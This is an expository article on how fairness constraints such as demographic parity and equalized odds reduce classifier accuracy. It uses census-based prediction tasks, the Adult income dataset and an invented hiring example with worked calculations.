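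Pinzón and colleagues prove that when people can have only finitely many combinations of features, the achievable pairs of error and equal-opportunity gap form a convex polygon, which makes the straight line a worst case. If one classifier can remove a gap entirely by losing four points of accuracy, another can halve it by losing two points or less. Convexity also means that removing each further point of the gap lowers accuracy at least as much as removing the one before. Xian and Zhao observed accuracy dropping faster at strict tolerances in their experiments, though they attribute some of this to sampling error and to mistakes in predicting people's group.

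Replacing predictions at random means that people with identical features can get different decisions, which a bank or court may find unacceptable. The formula does not require anyone to deploy such a rule, but if the law forbids randomization, the best permitted classifier could lose somewhat more accuracy than the formula allows. Exact equalized odds often involves randomization anyway. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of five percentage points removed the need for it.

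The formula can also be used to identify a poor intervention. On ACSIncome, Ding and colleagues tested learned fair representations, a pre-processing method that re-encodes each person's data. It narrowed the gap in selection rates only from 17.7 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by three points. Random replacement with q = 0.062 would have narrowed the gap by the same amount. Since m is at least 50%, it would have lowered accuracy by at most 0.062 × 31.7, or just under two points. The method's settings came from a tutorial for a different dataset, so better tuning might have helped. Fairea, a benchmarking method, turns this kind of comparison into a general test.

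### Headroom in five census tasks

Ding and colleagues built five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Unusually, they report the accuracy of majority-class prediction beside that of their models. The table uses their 2018 figures for the whole country. The last column applies the mixing formula. Losing one point of accuracy is always enough to remove at least 1/(A* − m) of a disparity, where A* − m is the headroom in points.

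| Task: predict whether a person… | Majority-class prediction | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Headroom of gradient boosting | Disparity that one point can always remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSEmployment: has a job | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 21.8 points | 5% |
| ACSIncome: earns over $50,000 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% | 16.6 points | 6% |
| ACSTravelTime: commutes for over 20 minutes | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% | 8.7 points | 11% |
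| ACSPublicCoverage: has public health insurance | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% | 8.3 points | 12% |
| ACSMobility: lived at the same address a year ago | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% | 2.1 points | 48% |

A one-point loss of accuracy is less than a twentieth of gradient boosting's gain over majority-class prediction on ACSEmployment, but almost half of the gain on ACSMobility. An intervention that halved a disparity on ACSMobility while losing one point would therefore have done little better than random replacement. The same result on ACSEmployment would be much better than random replacement, which would lose almost 11 points.

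Logistic regression on ACSMobility is only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than predicting that nobody had moved, a difference of one person in 1,000. If an intervention lowered its accuracy by one point, to 72.7%, the model would be less accurate than that baseline. Readers couldn't tell this from a paper that reported only the one-point drop.

Headroom can also be low because the label is hard to predict. ACSTravelTime has the most balanced classes of the five tasks, so the upper limit on its accuracy cost, min(π, 1 − π), is 43.7 points. But its headroom is close to that of ACSPublicCoverage, where 70.2% of people have the majority label, because commuting time is hard to predict from the available features. ACSMobility has imbalanced classes and a label that is hard to predict. Ding and colleagues restricted it to people aged 18 to 35 because more than 90% of the general population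 had stayed at the same address. Without that restriction, no model's headroom could have reached ten points.

Headroom also depends on the model. Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of these tasks, and their best accuracy was 71.3% on ACSTravelTime and 83.1% on ACSEmployment. If the majority shares match those in the table, the headroom is 15.0 and 26.4 points instead of 8.7 and 21.8. The shares may differ slightly because Cruz and Hardt used only the four largest racial groups. A weak unconstrained model therefore gives a lower cap on the accuracy cost than the best available model would, while min(π, 1 − π) is the same for every model.

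Both limits apply to the largest possible drop in accuracy, so a low limit does not by itself explain a small measured drop. In Ding and colleagues' experiment with different income cut-offs on the Adult data, accuracy dropped less with a cut-off near $50,000 than with one near $25,000, where the classes are more even. Part of such a difference can arise because the fairness criterion really does make fewer decisions worse.

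## How much of the smaller cost is real: an example at three levels of imbalance

In real data, class balance rarely changes alone. Moving the income cut-off in the Adult dataset, for example, also changes how predictable the label is and how far apart the groups' base rates are. In an invented example, we can make the positive label rarer while keeping the groups and the information about each person the same. If the example is small enough, we can also find the most accurate fair classifier by hand instead of relying on a training method.

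### An employer, two groups and one test

An employer receives applications from two groups of equal size, A and B. Applicants who would do the job well are "suitable" and have the positive label. Everyone takes a test. In both groups, 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones pass. The classifier sees each applicant's group and test result, and a positive prediction means a job offer.

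For the first job, the odds that an applicant is suitable are 3:2 in group A and 2:3 in group B, so half of all applicants are suitable. The employer then advertises two harder jobs. In both groups, the odds for the second job are a quarter of those for the first, and the odds for the third are a ninth of those for the first. Each job is named below by its overall share of suitable applicants: the 50% job, the 21% job and the 11% job.

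By Bayes' rule, passing the test multiplies an applicant's odds by four (80% divided by 20%), and failing it divides them by four. Ma and colleagues write the same rule in logarithms, as the log-odds before seeing a person's features plus a term for those features. Making the job harder lowers the first term by the same amount for everyone and doesn't change the second. Each cell below gives group A's figure, then group B's.

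| Job | Suitable | Pass the test | Chance that someone who passed is suitable | Chance that someone who failed is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0%, 40.0% | 56.0%, 44.0% | 85.7%, 72.7% | 27.3%, 14.3% |
| 21% | 27.3%, 14.3% | 36.4%, 28.6% | 60.0%, 40.0% | 8.6%, 4.0% |
| 11% | 14.3%, 6.9% | 28.6%, 24.1% | 40.0%, 22.9% | 4.0%, 1.8% |

### The accuracy cost of demographic parity

If an applicant is suitable with probability p, an offer is correct with probability p and a rejection with probability 1 − p. Switching from a rejection to an offer therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2p − 1, so the unconstrained classifier makes an offer to everyone whose p is above one half. Under demographic parity, both groups must have the same offer rate, and the most accurate way to reach a given rate is to start with the people who passed. The remaining step is to find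 the most accurate common rate.

For the 50% job, the unconstrained classifier selects everyone who passed the test and is 80% accurate in both groups. With 700 applicants in each group, it makes 392 offers in A and 308 in B. The employer could equalise the selection rates by withdrawing 84 offers in group A. Six in seven of the people affected are suitable, so 72 withdrawals are mistakes and 12 are corrections. The net loss is 60 correct decisions out of 1,400, or 4.3 percentage points. Making 84 extra offers to people in group B who failed the test has the same net loss, since six in seven of them are unsuitable, and no other way of equalising the rates has a smaller one.

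For the 21% job, the unconstrained classifier selects only people in group A who passed. It is 82.86% accurate, compared with 79.22% for rejecting everyone, so its headroom is 3.64 points. Demographic parity requires the employer to match each offer in A with one in B. An offer to someone in A who passed adds 0.2 correct decisions on average, and an offer to someone in B who passed removes 0.2. These cancel, so no fair classifier is more accurate than rejecting everyone.

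For the 11% job, even someone in group A who passed has only a 40% chance of being suitable, so the unconstrained classifier rejects everyone. This already satisfies demographic parity.

| Job | Accuracy floor | Unconstrained accuracy | Offer rates in A and B before the constraint | Best accuracy under demographic parity | Accuracy cost | Share of headroom lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 56.0%, 44.0% | 75.7% | 4.3 points | 14% |
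| 21% | 79.2% | 82.9% | 36.4%, 0% | 79.2% | 3.6 points | 100% |
| 11% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 0%, 0% | 89.4% | 0 points | no headroom |

The constraint reduces accuracy less for the 21% job than for the 50% job, but at 21% it removes the classifier's entire gain over majority-class prediction. For the 11% job, the classifier had no such gain to begin with. A study that reported only the cost column would suggest that fairness requires a smaller loss of accuracy as suitable applicants become rarer, although the test is equally informative for all three jobs.

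### Two fair rules with the same accuracy

For the 21% job, at least one other fair rule ties with rejecting everyone for the highest accuracy. Suppose each group has 770 applicants, of whom 280 pass in A and 220 pass in B. The employer could make offers to all 220 who pass in B and to 220 of the 280 who pass in A, chosen by lottery, so that two-sevenths of each group get offers. Of the 440 people selected, 220 are suitable (132 in A and 88 in B). The 220 correct offers offset the 220 wrong ones, so this rule is as accurate as rejecting everyone.

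The first rule makes offers to 220 of the 320 suitable applicants and raises group B's offer rate from zero to 28.6%. The second makes offers to none of them. This is levelling down, since group A loses its offers and group B gains nothing. Balanced accuracy is 75.4% for the first rule and 50% for the second.

The tie is exact because the example is symmetric. The groups' original odds, 3:2 in A and 2:3 in B, are reciprocals, and dividing them by four exactly cancels the effect of passing the test. People who passed are therefore back at 3:2 in A and 2:3 in B, or 60% and 40%, which are equally far from one half. Making offers would be more accurate than rejecting everyone if the job were slightly easier or group A were larger, and less accurate if the job were slightly harder or group B were larger.

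The threshold rule that Yang and colleagues derive also helps explain the tie. When the groups are the same size, demographic parity moves their thresholds by equal amounts in opposite directions. The thresholds reach 60% in A and 40% in B at the same time, so everyone who passed is then exactly at their group's threshold. Yang and colleagues assume that probabilities vary continuously, so large blocks of people can't share the same score. Real models usually produce finer scores than a single pass or fail, so an exact tie involving this many people would be unusual.

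### The cost does not fall steadily

The cost is 4.3, 3.6 and zero points at the three levels of difficulty, but it does not decline steadily between them. If the original odds are divided by 8/3, 36% of group A and 20% of group B are suitable. People in group B who passed then have exactly a 50% chance of being suitable, so selecting them does not change accuracy. If the employer makes offers to everyone who passed, the offer rates are 41.6% in A and 32.0% in B. Withdrawing offers in A until the rates match reduces overall accuracy by only 1.8 points.

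If the job is slightly harder than that, the unconstrained classifier selects nobody in group B, and the gap in offer rates jumps from 9.6 points to almost 42. The accuracy loss from the fairness constraint then rises as the job gets harder, reaching 3.6 points for the 21% job, before falling to zero when the original odds are divided by six. So as suitable applicants become rarer, the loss falls, rises and falls again.

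Equalized odds is an even clearer exception. For the 50% job, it does not reduce accuracy, because selecting everyone who passed already gives both groups a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. For the 21% job, the unconstrained classifier has a true positive rate of 80% in A and zero in B. The most accurate rule that satisfies equalized odds is to select everyone who passed, which is 80% accurate, 2.9 points lower than the unconstrained classifier. For the 11% job, equalized odds again does not reduce accuracy.

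Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, explain part of this pattern. They consider a fixed model whose internal representations of people with the same true label have the same distribution in every group, which implies equalized odds. They prove that this property still holds when base rates change, as long as the features of people with each label stay the same. The corresponding property for demographic parity is not guaranteed to hold. In the employer's case, selecting everyone who passed meets equalized odds for all three jobs. The disparity appears for the 21% job because maximising accuracy changes the selection rule.

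### Repeating the example with balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, however rare suitable applicants become. Menon and Williamson show that maximising it means setting the threshold at the overall base rate instead of one half. For all three jobs, everyone who passed is above that threshold and everyone who failed is below it. The unconstrained classifier therefore selects all of those who passed and only those who passed, and its balanced accuracy is 80% for each job.

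| Job | Gap in offer rates before the constraint | Decisions changed per 1,000 applicants | Balanced accuracy under demographic parity | Cost in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.0 points | 60 | 75.7% | 4.3 points |
| 21% | 7.8 points | 39 | 78.0% | 2.0 points |
| 11% | 4.4 points | 22 | 79.0% | 1.0 point |

For example, the 21% job has 770 applicants in each group, and the employer starts with 280 offers in A and 220 in B. The best way to equalise the offer rates is to make 60 extra offers to people in group B who failed the test, of whom 4% are suitable. On average, that adds 2.4 suitable people and 57.6 unsuitable ones. The true positive rate rises by 2.4/320, or 0.75 points, and the true negative rate falls by 57.6/1,220, or 4.7 points, so their average falls by about two points. Withdrawing 60 offers in group A would lower the average by about 4.6 points, because 36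 of those people are suitable and there are only 320 suitable applicants in total.

Balanced accuracy therefore shows a smaller but nonzero cost for the harder jobs. From the 50% job to the 11% job, the cost falls by 3.3 points in balanced accuracy and by the full 4.3 points in ordinary accuracy. A point of one measure is not worth a point of the other, and the two measures lead to different unconstrained classifiers, so it would be too precise to say that three-quarters of the fall is real.

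The number of changed decisions is easier to interpret. If the employer always starts by selecting everyone who passed, equalising the offer rates requires 60 changes per 1,000 applicants for the 50% job and 22 for the 11% job. This reduction is real in the sense that the constraint affects fewer people. But the number of changes falls to 37% of its level for the 50% job, while the loss in balanced accuracy falls to 24%. The extra reduction comes from the measure, because each wrong offer has a smaller effect on the true negative rate when there are more unsuitable applicants.

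For the 21% job, the cost is larger in ordinary accuracy (3.6 points) than in balanced accuracy (2.0 points). This is because the unconstrained classifier tuned for ordinary accuracy starts with a gap of 36.4 points, while the one tuned for balanced accuracy starts with a gap of only 7.8. Ordinary accuracy on imbalanced data can therefore make the cost of a fairness criterion look larger as well as smaller.

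Tuning for balanced accuracy can also lower overall accuracy. Selecting everyone who passed is 80% accurate for the 11% job, over nine points below rejecting everyone. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect on real data, in neural networks trained to minimise balanced error and meet equalized odds. On COMPAS, where the classes are nearly balanced, this approach raised the groups' summed error rates less than the other fair methods tested. On the more imbalanced Adult data, it raised the summed error considerably, but it was the only method that almost equalised the error rates of men and women.

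### Why rare labels bring base rates closer together

When every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, the gap in selection rates equals the difference between those two rates multiplied by the gap in base rates. In the example, that is 0.6 (80% minus 20%) times the base-rate gap. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in general, a classifier satisfying equalized odds never has a larger gap in selection rates than in base rates. So the offer rates of people who pass the test move closer together because the base-rate gap shrinks, from 20.0 to 13.0 to 7.4 points.

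This shrinkage is partly unavoidable. The overall base rate π is an average of the two groups' base rates, and neither can be negative. If the groups are equal in size and π is 1%, the widest possible gap is two points, with 2% positive in one group and none in the other. If the group with the higher base rate makes up a share α of the population, the gap is at most π/α. When almost everyone has a positive label, the same argument applies to the negative labels. If 98% of applicants repay and the groups are equal, their repayment rates can differ by at most four points.

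The gap also shrinks well before it reaches that maximum. For all three jobs, the odds in group A are 2.25 times those in group B, a difference of about 0.81 in log-odds. A small change in log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much, so the gap is roughly 0.81 × π(1 − π). The factor π(1 − π) is largest when half of the labels are positive, and it falls from 0.25 for the 50% job to 0.095 for the 11% job. With the same odds ratio, a job for which only 1% of applicants were suitable would have a base-rate gap of about 0.8 percentage points.

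Whether a narrower gap means a smaller inequality depends on whether we compare the groups by difference or by ratio. The share of suitable applicants in group A is 1.5 times that in group B for the 50% job and 2.1 times for the 11% job, so the ratio is larger for the 11% job even though the difference is smaller. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) defend the difference in rates as a measure of discrimination but acknowledge that similar arguments support a ratio. When they discuss statistical tests for such a difference, they assume that neither proportion is extreme, an assumption that is weakest when the positive label is rare.

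### The cost for a perfect predictor

A perfect predictor separates the effect of the base-rate gap from the effect of prediction errors. Its disparity in selection rates is exactly the base-rate gap. Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, gives the least accuracy it must lose to remove the disparity:

min(α, 1 − α) × (π_A − π_B),

where A is the favoured group, the one with the higher base rate, and α is its share of the population.

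The formula comes from comparing two options. The employer could lower the favoured group's selection rate by the full gap, which makes a share π_A − π_B of that group's decisions wrong, or α(π_A − π_B) of all decisions. Or it could raise the other group's rate by the same amount, which makes (1 − α)(π_A − π_B) of all decisions wrong. Mixing the two gives a share in between, so changing only the smaller group's rate causes the fewest wrong decisions.

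In the employer's example, a perfect predictor would lose 10.0, 6.5 and 3.7 points for the three jobs. The loss falls because there are fewer decisions to change, not because the classifier rarely predicts the rare label, since a perfect predictor finds every suitable applicant. As a share of headroom, however, the loss rises from 20% to 31% to 35%, because the headroom shrinks faster than the base-rate gap.

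The calculation assumes that the employer can change the total number of offers. If the total must stay fixed, one group's rate has to fall while the other's rises, and the minimum loss in accuracy becomes 2α(1 − α)(π_A − π_B). Fixing the total makes no difference when the groups are the same size, but on Adult it raises a perfect predictor's minimum loss from 6.5 points to about 8.7.

An imperfect model can lose less accuracy than a perfect one for the same reduction in disparity. Every decision changed in a perfect predictor is a new mistake, but an imperfect model can change decisions about people near the threshold, where it was almost as likely to be wrong as right. Žliobaitė tested a method called massaging on the Adult dataset. Before training, it relabels some borderline men as low earners and an equal number of borderline women as high earners. Massaging reduced the gap in logistic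 regression's selection rates from 17.6 to 6.9 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 1.4 points, from 84.9% to 83.5%. By the formula, a perfect predictor would lose about 3.5 points for the same reduction.

### The lower bound on the groups' errors

The formula is related to Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the groups' summed error rates, which holds for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity. The bound equals the base-rate gap, and its proof takes two steps:

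1. A group's error rate is at least the distance between its selection rate and its base rate. If 27% of a group is suitable and the employer selects 20%, at least 7% of the decisions must be wrong.
2. Demographic parity gives both groups the same selection rate. The distances from one common rate to two base rates add up to at least the distance between the base rates.

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the gap or more. Any remaining disparity in selection rates lowers the bound by the same amount. The bound also leads to Žliobaitė's formula, because overall error is at least min(α, 1 − α) times the sum of the two groups' error rates.

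For the three jobs, the bound on the summed errors is 20.0, 13.0 and 7.4 points, while the best fair classifiers have summed errors of 48.6, 41.6 and 21.2 points. Most of that error comes from the test, which gives the wrong result for a fifth of applicants. The bound correctly shows that demographic parity excludes fewer classifiers as the base rates converge, but it does not predict how much accuracy a real model will lose. It also does not determine which group the loss falls on, and Parikh and colleagues note that it may fall entirely on one. For the 50% job, the employer can make all the additional mistakes in group A or all of them in group B.

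Zhao and Gordon also trained neural networks to predict income on Adult, each paired with a second network that tried to detect a person's sex from the first network's internal representation. A coefficient set how strongly training penalised the first network when the second succeeded.

| Coefficient | Overall error | Summed group errors | Gap in selection rates | Lower bound on summed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
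| No intervention | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points | 16.5 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points | 16.9 points |

A coefficient of 5 closed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising it to 50 narrowed the gap by only another 0.4 points and lowered accuracy by a further 3.5 points. The bound barely changed, so it does not account for that further loss. Randomly replacing an eighth of the first model's predictions with "low income" would have narrowed the gap by the same amount and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the additional loss therefore came from the training method, not from demographic parity.

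The exact minimum error depends on how uncertain the labels are. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this uncertainty under demographic parity, for any number of groups and classes, when the classifier can use group membership and randomize its decisions. It expresses the minimum as a Wasserstein-barycenter problem, which means finding one common distribution that every group can reach with the least total change. In the employer's example, this means finding the best common offer rate.

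### How closely the label and the group are aligned

The base-rate gap describes whole groups, while the accuracy cost depends on the particular people whose decisions change. Menon and Williamson analyse the trade-off at that level. Let η(x) be the probability that a person with features x has a positive label, and g(x) the probability that they belong to group A. The best classifier under a penalty for disparity selects people for whom

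η(x) > c + λ(g(x) − c̄),

where c is the usual threshold, λ is the strength of the penalty and c̄ is a reference value for group membership. If λ is positive, people who probably belong to group A face a higher threshold, and people who probably do not face a lower one.

The cost is the distance between η(x) and c, added up over everyone whose decision changes and divided by the total number of people. For ordinary accuracy, c is one half and the result is doubled. If a lottery makes some of the decisions, an extra term counts partial changes in proportion. Alignment is strong when the people the model is most confident about selecting also clearly belong to the favoured group, so the constraint has to reverse confident decisions.

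This explains how the 50% and 21% jobs can lose similar amounts of accuracy. For the 50% job, the constraint changes 6% of all decisions, and each change loses 0.71 correct decisions on average, for a total of 4.3 points. For the 21% job, rejecting everyone changes 18.2% of decisions, three times as many. But the model was much less sure about those decisions, so each change loses only 0.2 on average, for a total of 3.6 points.

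Alignment can also change the cost when class balance stays the same. In one of Menon and Williamson's examples, x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the label is positive whenever x is above zero, so the overall base rate is always 50%. People belong to group A if x is above a cut-off t. At t = 0, group and label coincide, and demographic parity reduces a perfect predictor's accuracy by 50 points. At t = 0.5, group A is a quarter of the population and everyone in it is positive, compared with a third of group B. The perfect-predictor formula gives a cost of 1/4 × 2/3, or 16.7 points. The cost falls by two-thirds, partly because group A is smaller and partly because group membership is less closely tied to the label.

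## What changes when the income cut-off in the Adult data is moved

In the employer example, class balance changes while the test stays equally informative. The closest experiment on real data moves an income cut-off instead. Adult records only whether a person earned more than $50,000, so Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from census records that include each person's income. They could then set the cut-off anywhere and compare how much accuracy was lost to fairness interventions at different cut-offs.

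### Rebuilding the dataset

Adult's documentation names its source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean several products of the US Census Bureau. Ding and colleagues traced it to an annual supplement of the Current Population Survey. They matched the variables one at a time and accepted a candidate only if every row in Adult had an exact counterpart in the census records on that variable and all the earlier ones. Thirteen of the 15 variables matched exactly, and country of birth came very close. They left out the remaining variable, a statistical weight that does not describe the person. The rebuilt dataset has more rows than the original (49,531 versus 48,842), probably because the original compilers used that weight when deciding whom to include.

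### Why $50,000 is an extreme cut-off

The median US income in 1994 was $26,000. An income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Almost all women and Black people in Adult therefore have the low-income label, which makes it easy to predict. A standard logistic regression is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Ding and colleagues call this unusual, because models often perform worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

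Predicting a low income for every woman is already 88.6% accurate, so the model adds only about four points. Since women are 32.5% of the dataset, the model's accuracy for men must be about 81%. That is lower than its accuracy for women, but about 12 points better than predicting a low income for every man.

### The accuracy cost at different cut-offs

Ding and colleagues varied the cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each cut-off, they trained a gradient-boosted model on 32,094 people and tested it on 13,755. They then applied three interventions that aim for demographic parity between men and women: learned fair representations, an in-training method that enforces the criterion as a constraint, and post-processing that adjusts thresholds. The accuracy drop needed for parity was significantly larger near $25,000 than near $50,000. The results were very similar for equal opportunity,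 which they tested with only the in-training and post-processing methods. They plot the drops but do not tabulate them.

When the in-training method enforced demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity also rose steadily with the cut-off. A study that used only the $50,000 label and reported only accuracy and selection rates would not show this increase.

At high cut-offs, the gap in true positive rates also becomes hard to measure, because only people with positive labels count towards it. If the test set has the same proportions as Adult, it contains about 500 women who earn more than $50,000. With a true positive rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the gap is then almost five percentage points. If only 3% of women earned more than a higher cut-off, about 130 would remain, and the margin would exceed eight points. Ding and colleagues found that the wide intervals at high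 cut-offs made it hard to compare interventions for equal opportunity.

### What else moves with the cut-off

The fairness constraint lowers accuracy more when the cut-off is near $25,000, as the cap on accuracy loss would suggest. A cut-off near the median splits people about evenly, so the cap is close to 50 points, compared with about 24 points at $50,000. But the lower cap at $50,000 does not show that constant prediction caused the smaller drop there. At that cut-off, the unconstrained model on the rebuilt data was 86.4% accurate, about ten points more than predicting a low income for everyone would achieve. It found 58.0% of high-earning White people and 46.5% of high-earning Black people, so it was far from making that constant prediction. Ding and colleagues do not test whether the constrained models came closer to it.

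Moving the cut-off also changes the gap between the groups' base rates. The table below shows how large this effect could be. Its last column is hypothetical and assumes that men's odds of earning more than the cut-off stay about 3.5 times women's, as they are at $50,000.

| | $50,000 cut-off | Median cut-off, same odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people above the cut-off | 24.8% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy floor | 75.2% | 50.0% |
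| Men and women above the cut-off | 31.2%, 11.4% | 59.8%, 29.6% |
| Gap in base rates | 19.9 points | 30.3 points |
| Least accuracy a perfect predictor loses under demographic parity | 6.5 points | 9.8 points |

Even a perfect predictor would lose about 50% more accuracy with the cut-off at the median income, so some of the larger accuracy loss near $25,000 could occur because more decisions have to change.

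The cut-off also changes what the model has to predict. About 26% of people earned between $26,000 and $50,000, so just over half of those above the median cut-off fall below the $50,000 one. The features that best predict the label may also change. Suppose working hours best predict who earns more than $25,000, while education best predicts who earns more than $50,000. If men and women differ more in hours than in education, enforcing parity would reduce accuracy more at the lower cut-off, even with the same class balance and the same gap in base rates.

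Sakata and Fukuchi prove that, for their post-processed classifier, the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is most favourable when predicted probabilities cluster near the threshold that meets the fairness criterion most strictly. Meeting the criterion can therefore reduce accuracy by different amounts at two income cut-offs with the same accuracy floor if the model's scores are distributed differently.

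With the rebuilt data, one could compare the $50,000 cut-off, which about 24% of people exceed, with a much lower one that 76% exceed. Always predicting the majority class would be about 76% accurate at both. If class balance alone determined the accuracy loss from a fairness intervention, the loss would be similar at the two cut-offs. A large difference would suggest that the base-rate gap between groups or the features also affect it.

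Part of the larger drop near $25,000 could also come from using settings tuned for a different cut-off. Ding and colleagues chose the settings for learned fair representations by a search at $50,000, and checked at the same cut-off that their base model slightly outperformed the default one. Tuning is a less plausible explanation for the in-training method, which they ran with default settings, and for post-processing, which only adjusts the finished model's predictions.

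### Later studies that move the cut-off

Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, set the income cut-off at every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th in both Adult and ACSIncome. They were studying how anonymising data affects fairness, but they also trained models on the original data. Gaps in selection rates and true positive rates were largest at the middle cut-offs. This fits the table, where the base-rate gap is wider at the median. They applied no fairness intervention, so their results show the size of the disparity but not how much accuracy is lost by removing it.

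They advise against splitting incomes near the median, because cut-offs below the 30th or above the 70th percentile give smaller disparities. The usual $50,000 cut-off in Adult is at the 76th percentile, which fits this advice, but Ding and colleagues criticise it for understating disparities. For evaluating interventions, this criticism is stronger than the advice, because moving the cut-off changes which inequality the label measures without making anyone's income or treatment more equal.

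In *FETA*, Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi (2022) chose a $30,000 cut-off for the rebuilt data because they interpreted the earlier experiment as showing that unfairness was most severe near that level. They required a neural network to give the same prediction to any two people who differ only in sensitive attributes such as sex and race, a condition which a model also meets if it predicts the same outcome for everyone. Correcting the predictions after training lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 73.2%. When they retrained the network on examples that violated the condition before correcting its predictions, accuracy fell only to 79.5%. How much the same guarantee reduced accuracy at a single cut-off therefore depended on the method, so a comparison between cut-offs needs methods that work about equally well at each one.

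### Resampling people instead of relabelling them

A cleaner experiment would keep everyone's label and change the mix of people in the data. Sex and income level (high or low) divide Adult into four cells. Sampling people at random within each cell leaves its distribution of features unchanged, apart from sampling error. The researcher can then choose the cell sizes to set the overall base rate, the gap between men's and women's base rates, and the share of women separately. Brzezinski and colleagues resampled Adult in a similar way to compare fairness measures.

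Balancing the classes in Adult while keeping the 19.9-point gap would require 56.5% of men and 36.6% of women to have high incomes. Adult has only 1,669 high-income women, so the balanced sample could contain at most about 4,560 women, and about 9,470 men if the share of each sex stays the same. The sample with Adult's original base rates would also have to be limited to about 14,000 people, because otherwise a difference in the accuracy lost to a fairness intervention might only reflect the amount of training data.

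The researcher also has to decide whether keeping inequality unchanged means fixing the gap or the odds ratio. If the classes are balanced and the gap stays at 19.9 points, the odds ratio falls from about 3.5 to 2.3. If the odds ratio stays at about 3.5 instead, the gap widens to about 30 points. Running the experiment both ways would show how much the result depends on this choice.

*FairSplit* (2026) uses this kind of design to isolate the effect of the gap in base rates. The task is to predict whether a person in a celebrity photograph is smiling, with gender as the group. The experiment resamples the four combinations of gender and smiling to change the gap while keeping the overall base rate, the gender split and the sample size fixed. At every gap size, the intervention cut the difference in selection rates by roughly half or more, but the loss in average precision grew with the gap.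 Average precision measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Class imbalance cannot explain the growing loss, because the overall base rate never changed. A matching experiment on class imbalance would hold the gap fixed and vary the overall base rate.

Simulated data allow similar control over base rates. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, generated 3,000 datasets for each of six combinations of group size and base rate. They tested reweighting, a pre-processing method that gives more weight to rare combinations of group and label. In one condition, 13.5% of a minority group had positive labels, compared with 10% of the majority. For logistic regression, reweighting raised the minority's miss rate (the share of positive cases the model missed) from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members.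 This increase accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction in the gap between the groups' miss rates.

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every condition for all six model types, partly because few predictions changed. The minority's rate of positive predictions fell by 1.5 points, but the minority was a fifth of the population, so the net change was 0.3% of all predictions. The study shows that when positive labels are rare, one group can suffer a substantial loss while overall accuracy barely changes. It does not show that accuracy would fall more with balanced classes, because the overall base rate stayed between about 8% and 12% in every condition.

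Resampling to balance the classes can also remove the difference in base rates between men and women. *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (2022) reports that on an Adult test set with equal numbers of men and women in each income class, always predicting one class was perfectly fair and about as accurate as baseline models trained without regard to fairness. The study therefore made all four combinations of sex and income the same size, which lowers the accuracy of constant prediction to 50%. This also gives men and women equal base rates, so a perfectly accurate model would satisfy demographic parity. Comparing the accuracy lost to a fairness intervention on the original and rebalanced test sets would therefore mix the effect of class balance with the effect of closing the base-rate gap.

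Even a well-controlled resampling experiment would need another test to show that constant prediction causes the small loss of accuracy on imbalanced data. Researchers could report the fair model's selection rate in each group, which would show whether the model had moved towards selecting nobody. They could also repeat the intervention with a minimum true positive rate for both groups. If the loss is small because the model selects almost nobody, this requirement should increase it sharply.

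### Differences between US states

The ACSIncome experiments provide another comparison, because the same $50,000 cut-off gives different base rates in different places. Post-processing for demographic parity between racial groups lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. When Ding and colleagues combined the results from all the separately trained state models, they found that post-processing lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 80.2%. The effect on disparity can vary as much as the loss of accuracy. Learned fair representations reduced the gap in selection rates by ten points in some states and by almost nothing in others.

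Class balance differs between states. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reports that 41.1% of people in California's 2018 sample earned more than $50,000, compared with about 37% in the national data. *Smallset Timelines* (Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues, 2022) reports median incomes of $45,000 in Connecticut, $36,000 in California and $31,100 in Utah in samples from 2015. The $50,000 cut-off is therefore close to the median in Connecticut and well above it in Utah.

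But the size of each racial group also varies between states, and that alone could produce the observed range of accuracy losses. Suppose two states have the same overall base rate, and in both the base rates of White and Black people differ by 15 percentage points. If Black people make up 5% of the two groups combined in one state, a perfect predictor would lose at least 0.75 percentage points of accuracy there under demographic parity. If they make up 30% in the other, it would lose at least 4.5.

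Attributing the variation to base rates would require each state's overall base rate, the base rate and size of each group, and the accuracy of the unconstrained model. A regression could then test whether fairness interventions reduce accuracy more in states with more balanced classes, after accounting for the other differences. But these factors are likely to be correlated, and fifty states are a small sample for separating them, so resampling every state to the same group sizes and base rates would be more convincing.

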